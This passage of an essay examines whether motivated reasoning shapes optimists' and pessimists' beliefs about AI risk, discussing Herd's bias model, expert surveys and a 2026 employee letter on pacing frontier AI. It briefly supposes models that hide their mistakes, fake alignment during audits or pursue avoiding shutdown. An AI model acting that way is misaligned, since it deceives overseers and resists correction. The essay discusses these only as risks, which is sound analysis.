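Such tests may eventually settle part of the dispute about alignment. Meanwhile, each side often attributes the other's beliefs to motivated reasoning. Pessimists say AI developers think alignment is solvable because they want to keep building AI, and optimists say people who predict disaster like to feel important. Either charge could be true, but it is hard to tell whether these people's wishes shaped their beliefs because, unlike the students in the lawsuit experiment, people who work on AI chose their sides.

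### The charge against optimists

The simplest version of the charge is about money. Someone whose salary and shares depend on an AI company would lose a great deal of money by concluding that the company should stop, along with status and work she enjoys. Even a person with no shares may prefer to think AI will go well, because otherwise she and everyone she loves might die.

Developers could also become overconfident through biases that have little to do with greed. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money for it as people who had been handed one, though both tickets had the same chance of winning. Developers who choose every detail of a model's training might similarly overrate their control over it. Software teams tend to keep working on failing approaches, so a laboratory with a powerful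 model that is hard to align might keep patching it instead of starting again. According to a review of 208 experiments, people come to like things they see often, so developers might come to trust a model because they use it every day.

Nobody has tested whether these effects make AI developers misjudge safety. Liking a familiar picture is quite different from judging whether a model will follow its users' instructions, so the experiments are only a reason to check.

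### The charge against pessimists

Suppose a young mathematician has a good salary, enjoyable work and the respect of her friends. She may still want her life to matter, and few careers could matter more than preventing AI from causing human extinction. She therefore has a motive to believe the arguments that AI is dangerous. If she joins a group worried about AI, she may gain friends and a job, and she would risk both by changing her mind.

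Agreement within a group may also impress people more than it should. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources), makes this charge. One participant worries that the arguments about AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that this is dangerous when the people judging them have been selected for agreeing.

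Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose ten people tell the mathematician that AI is dangerous, and each would be twice as likely to think so if it were true as if it were false. If all ten reached that view independently, her confidence should rise from 50% to 99.9%. If nine are repeating the tenth, it should rise only to 67%, because she has heard one independent opinion.

But optimists also form groups and repeat each other, and some selection effects hide alarming arguments. A person who thinks she knows an easy way to build a catastrophic AI has a good reason not to publish it. A forum might also contain more arguments that alignment is hard because those arguments are better, just as good arguments that the Earth is round are easier to find than good arguments that it is flat.

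Pessimists may also anchor on the format of the question. People asked for a probability as a percentage rarely write ten zeros after the decimal point, because the answer would look absurd. If the true chance of a disaster is that small, almost everyone will overestimate it. However, giving such a small number would require far more certainty than anyone can have about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

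### How reward could steer an argument

Seth Herd studied biases in intelligence analysis for a US government research programme before he moved to AI alignment. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) tries to explain how people who care about the truth end up believing what suits them. He thinks some people may be looking forward to a bright future, while others are attached to a theory, a group or an image of themselves as brave enough to face doom. He doesn't accuse optimists of greed or say which side is wrong about AI.

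His explanation is that the brain learns from reward. Finding the right answer usually feels good, but so does finding one that we or our friends will like, and the brain mixes these rewards when it predicts which thoughts are worth pursuing. Suppose a developer starts to read an argument that her training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. She half-notices that, if the argument is right, she will have to redo two years of work and admit to her colleagues that she was wrong. The thought is unpleasant, so her attention moves to a weak sentence. She never decides to ignore the argument, but she doesn't finish thinking it through. A researcher who has predicted disaster for ten years may have the same reaction to good audit results.

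Herd also suspects that people stop thinking about a question once they like the answer. Each step of their reasoning can then be correct even though the conclusion is biased.

Alignment leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning. Herd cites Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts can trust their intuition only if their field has stable patterns and they get plenty of practice and quick, clear feedback. Chess players have all of these, but people who forecast the effects of superintelligence get almost no feedback.

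Herd thinks small biases multiply, because people choose how to frame a question, then select evidence, judge it and remember it. He guesses that a researcher who selects her evidence carefully still favours her own view by a factor of 1.25 when she frames the question, 1.1 when she selects evidence, 1.12 when she judges it and 1.1 when she remembers it. These multiply to about 1.69. The people she trusts have the same biases, so he counts each factor twice, which gives about 2.9. He lowers this to 2.3 because the biases don't all push the same way. If the evidence supports even odds, she will believe the odds are 2.3 to 1 in favour of her view, or about 70%. With different guesses for the size of the biases, he puts a very careful thinker at 58% and someone in an echo chamber at 97%.

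### Objections to this account

Herd calls these figures very rough, and he calls the factor for framing a "pure wild guess". For a typical person, he sets the factor for selecting evidence at 1.9, because people in experiments were about 1.9 times as likely to choose an article that agreed with them as one that didn't. But that ratio doesn't measure how much the articles change their views. Suppose a woman reads four articles that support her view and two that oppose it. If each article changes the odds she gives her view by a factor of 1.2, the two extra supporting articles multiply those odds by 1.44, but if the factor is 2, they multiply them by 4. If she allows for having chosen the articles herself, the extra two may hardly matter. Biases may well compound, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

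An old objection applies here too: what looks like motivated reasoning may only reflect prior beliefs. Herd cites a 2025 proof by Little that if researchers know only roughly what people want and don't know their prior beliefs, an unbiased person with suitable prior beliefs would respond exactly as a biased one does. So when an optimist dismisses a worrying experiment, we can't tell from her reaction alone that she wanted to dismiss it. Herd replies that some newer experiments do separate wishes from prior beliefs. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to a nation's team after falsely telling them that their personality matched that nation's character. This slight loyalty had a small but clear effect on which claims they believed.

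People can also disagree widely without any wishful thinking, because they divide up the problem differently. Herd compares two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed three things that must all go right to avoid one, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Guesses that don't look extreme can produce a gap this large. Giving each of six steps to disaster a 60% chance yields a risk of about 5%, while giving each of three conditions for success a 40% chance yields a risk of about 94%. Each analyst may have picked the list that suited him, or one may just have started from what would cause a catastrophe and the other from what would prevent it.

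One commenter thought Herd came close to telling everyone to be less confident, although some people should be more confident. Herd replied that he had heard of dramatic overconfidence but not of underconfidence. Two readers then said they had found they were underconfident, one from a short quiz and the other from a few months of predicting on Metaculus. Another commenter argued that a person who has examined a hundred bad arguments against her view can reasonably expect the next one to be bad too. Herd agreed that high confidence is sometimes justified, but thought people claim this much more often than it is true.

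We also can't use his account to determine which side is more biased, because it predicts that people will avoid unpleasant thoughts but not which thoughts they will find unpleasant. We could explain an AI developer's pessimism about her own work by saying that she enjoys seeming far-sighted, or her optimism by saying that she enjoys her salary.

### Surveys of people with different stakes

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that company money doesn't explain beliefs about AI risk, because people without that money hold similar beliefs. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher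 priority.

This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the worry to sell their products. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that outside experts are just as concerned as company staff, because comparing the two groups would require their answers to the same questions. Academics have a stake too, since some hope to work for AI companies and others get grants to study the dangers.

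For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their objections to AI safety arguments. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

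Some experts may therefore be unworried because they haven't encountered the arguments, which would be ignorance rather than motivated reasoning. But people who are already worried are more likely to read the arguments, and people who dislike the conclusion may avoid them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought both sides together for eight weeks in 2023. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), covers 22 people. The concerned group, all experts on AI or on threats to human survival, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

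Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between them. So unfamiliarity with each other's case doesn't fully explain their disagreement.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics' median chance that AI would lead to extinction or a severe fall in human well-being within 1,000 years was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would change. A sceptic who wanted to feel safe in her own lifetime might give such answers, but so would one who had learned from years of forecasting that the world usually changes slowly. The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their answers don't show how common either view is.

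### Do AI companies profit from their own warnings?

Oddly, people use financial motives to explain opposite beliefs about AI risk. Some say company staff play down the danger because they profit from AI, while others say they exaggerate it for the same reason.

In June 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had filed preliminary applications to go public, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reported several charges of exaggeration. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims made for AI, said the companies' talk of slowing down looked to him like marketing to investors.

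These critics mostly describe a deliberate strategy, whereas people engaged in motivated reasoning believe what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes something closer to this. He thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely fears the risks of AI. But he says that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development would all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares.

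Alexander replies that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had AI companies. If so, the companies' interests can't have caused the original belief, though they could still affect how often the leaders repeat it and which remedies they prefer.

### The letter from company employees

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. No company or country could easily slow down alone, so they asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". One copy lists 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, Jan Leike and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

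People who only wanted to keep building would have little reason to sign the letter. But it didn't call for anyone to slow down yet, and employees didn't have to defy their employers to sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

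A signature is stronger evidence that the signer fears losing control of AI when signing is risky. Suppose 8% of employees who have that fear would sign a letter their employer likes, and so would 4% of those without it. A signature then only doubles the odds that the signer is afraid. If the employer opposed the letter, perhaps 4% of the fearful employees would still sign, but only 0.2% of the others, so a signature would multiply the odds by 20.

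A joint slowdown could also be profitable. A company that stops training new models on its own loses customers to its rivals, but if all of them stop, each saves billions of dollars and keeps selling the models it has. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI firm, makes a similar point in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, and adds that new rules could burden the cheaper open and Chinese models. A call for a joint slowdown could therefore be motivated by fear or by greed.

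The signature rates at different labs don't show whether employees signed out of self-interest or concern about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an informal count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of names and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Karpf says Anthropic is winning the race, so its staff might gain most from keeping the labs in their current order. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and they would sign for that reason.

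The signers didn't all agree either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than panic. Soares welcomed the letter but thought it played down the danger. He objected to the opening statement that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", because experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation range from 2% to over 90%. If he is right, the companies' interests made the letter too mild, which is the opposite of what Sacks suspects.

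Actions that go against a company's interests are better evidence of sincere concern than the letter. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is one example, though releasing an unreliable model could have hurt it more. Private doubts are also harder to explain as advertising. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. This account is second-hand and the sources are unnamed, so we can't infer from it what share of the staff felt this way.

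### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

A motive can explain why someone holds a belief, but the belief may still be true. A contractor who will be paid to build a bridge has an interest in calling the design safe, and many such designs are safe.

A contractor's interest in a bridge makes his word about its safety less informative. Suppose an independent engineer calls 90% of safe designs safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. If the town thinks the bridge is 50% likely to be safe and she says it is safe, the town should raise its estimate to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The contractor calls 95% of safe designs safe, but also 80% of unsafe ones. His saying "safe" should raise the estimate from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%. Learning about his interest doesn't make the bridge any less likely to be safe than it was before he spoke.

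If the contractor says the design is *unsafe*, the town should listen, because he says that about 20% of unsafe designs but only 5% of safe ones. The chance that the bridge is safe then falls from 50% to 20%. Many people treat warnings from AI companies as this kind of evidence, since the companies are criticising their own products. Sacks and Marcus think the warnings help the companies, which would make them more like the contractor's statement that a design is safe. How much the warnings count depends on which statement would serve the companies, and people disagree about that.

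Another engineer can check the contractor's calculations without taking his word for them, and readers can judge Amodei's plan in the same way. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them, and that evaluators who earn a fifth of what their colleagues earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Neither Amodei's shares in Anthropic nor any jealousy on Karpf's part would make this objection better or worse.

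Sound arguments can mislead if someone with a stake in the outcome chose them. If there are ten good arguments on each side and the contractor presents only his ten, all ten may hold up when checked and still give the town the wrong impression, so someone also has to ask his opponents for their arguments.

### Treating both sides alike

A reader who isn't sure whom to believe can apply the same rules to optimists and pessimists.

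A reader should discount testimony from people with a stake in the debate, but not their arguments. If Leike says he is optimistic, his job is a reason to give that less weight, and the same goes for a pessimist whose organisation raises money by warning of disaster. If either of them describes an experiment, the reader should look at the experiment. It also helps if people report two estimates, as Herd suggests, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. Readers can then avoid counting the same opinion several times.

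Second, she should write down in advance what would change her mind, and by how much. Suppose she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that weaker models will catch nearly all the faults researchers plant in stronger ones, and says this would lower her estimate to 10%. If they fail to, her estimate must rise to

(0.20 − 0.40 × 0.10) / 0.60 ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. She can't promise to be reassured by a success and then shrug off a failure. If she doesn't expect either result to change her estimate, the experiment isn't relevant to her view, and she shouldn't cite it afterwards.

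Third, she should ask whether she would have accepted the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. This question reduced bias in the death penalty study. A pessimist who says a model passed an audit only because it was pretending should ask whether she would have trusted that audit if the model had failed. An optimist who is encouraged when a model passes, and also encouraged when it fails because the developers caught the fault, should ask what result would worry her.

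A pass and a failure don't have to count equally, though. If 95% of aligned models and 80% of misaligned ones pass an audit, a pass is weak evidence of alignment, while a failure is fairly strong evidence against it, as with the contractor's two answers. The pessimist may be right to give a pass little weight, but she should be able to show that she wrote down a figure like the 80% before she saw the result.
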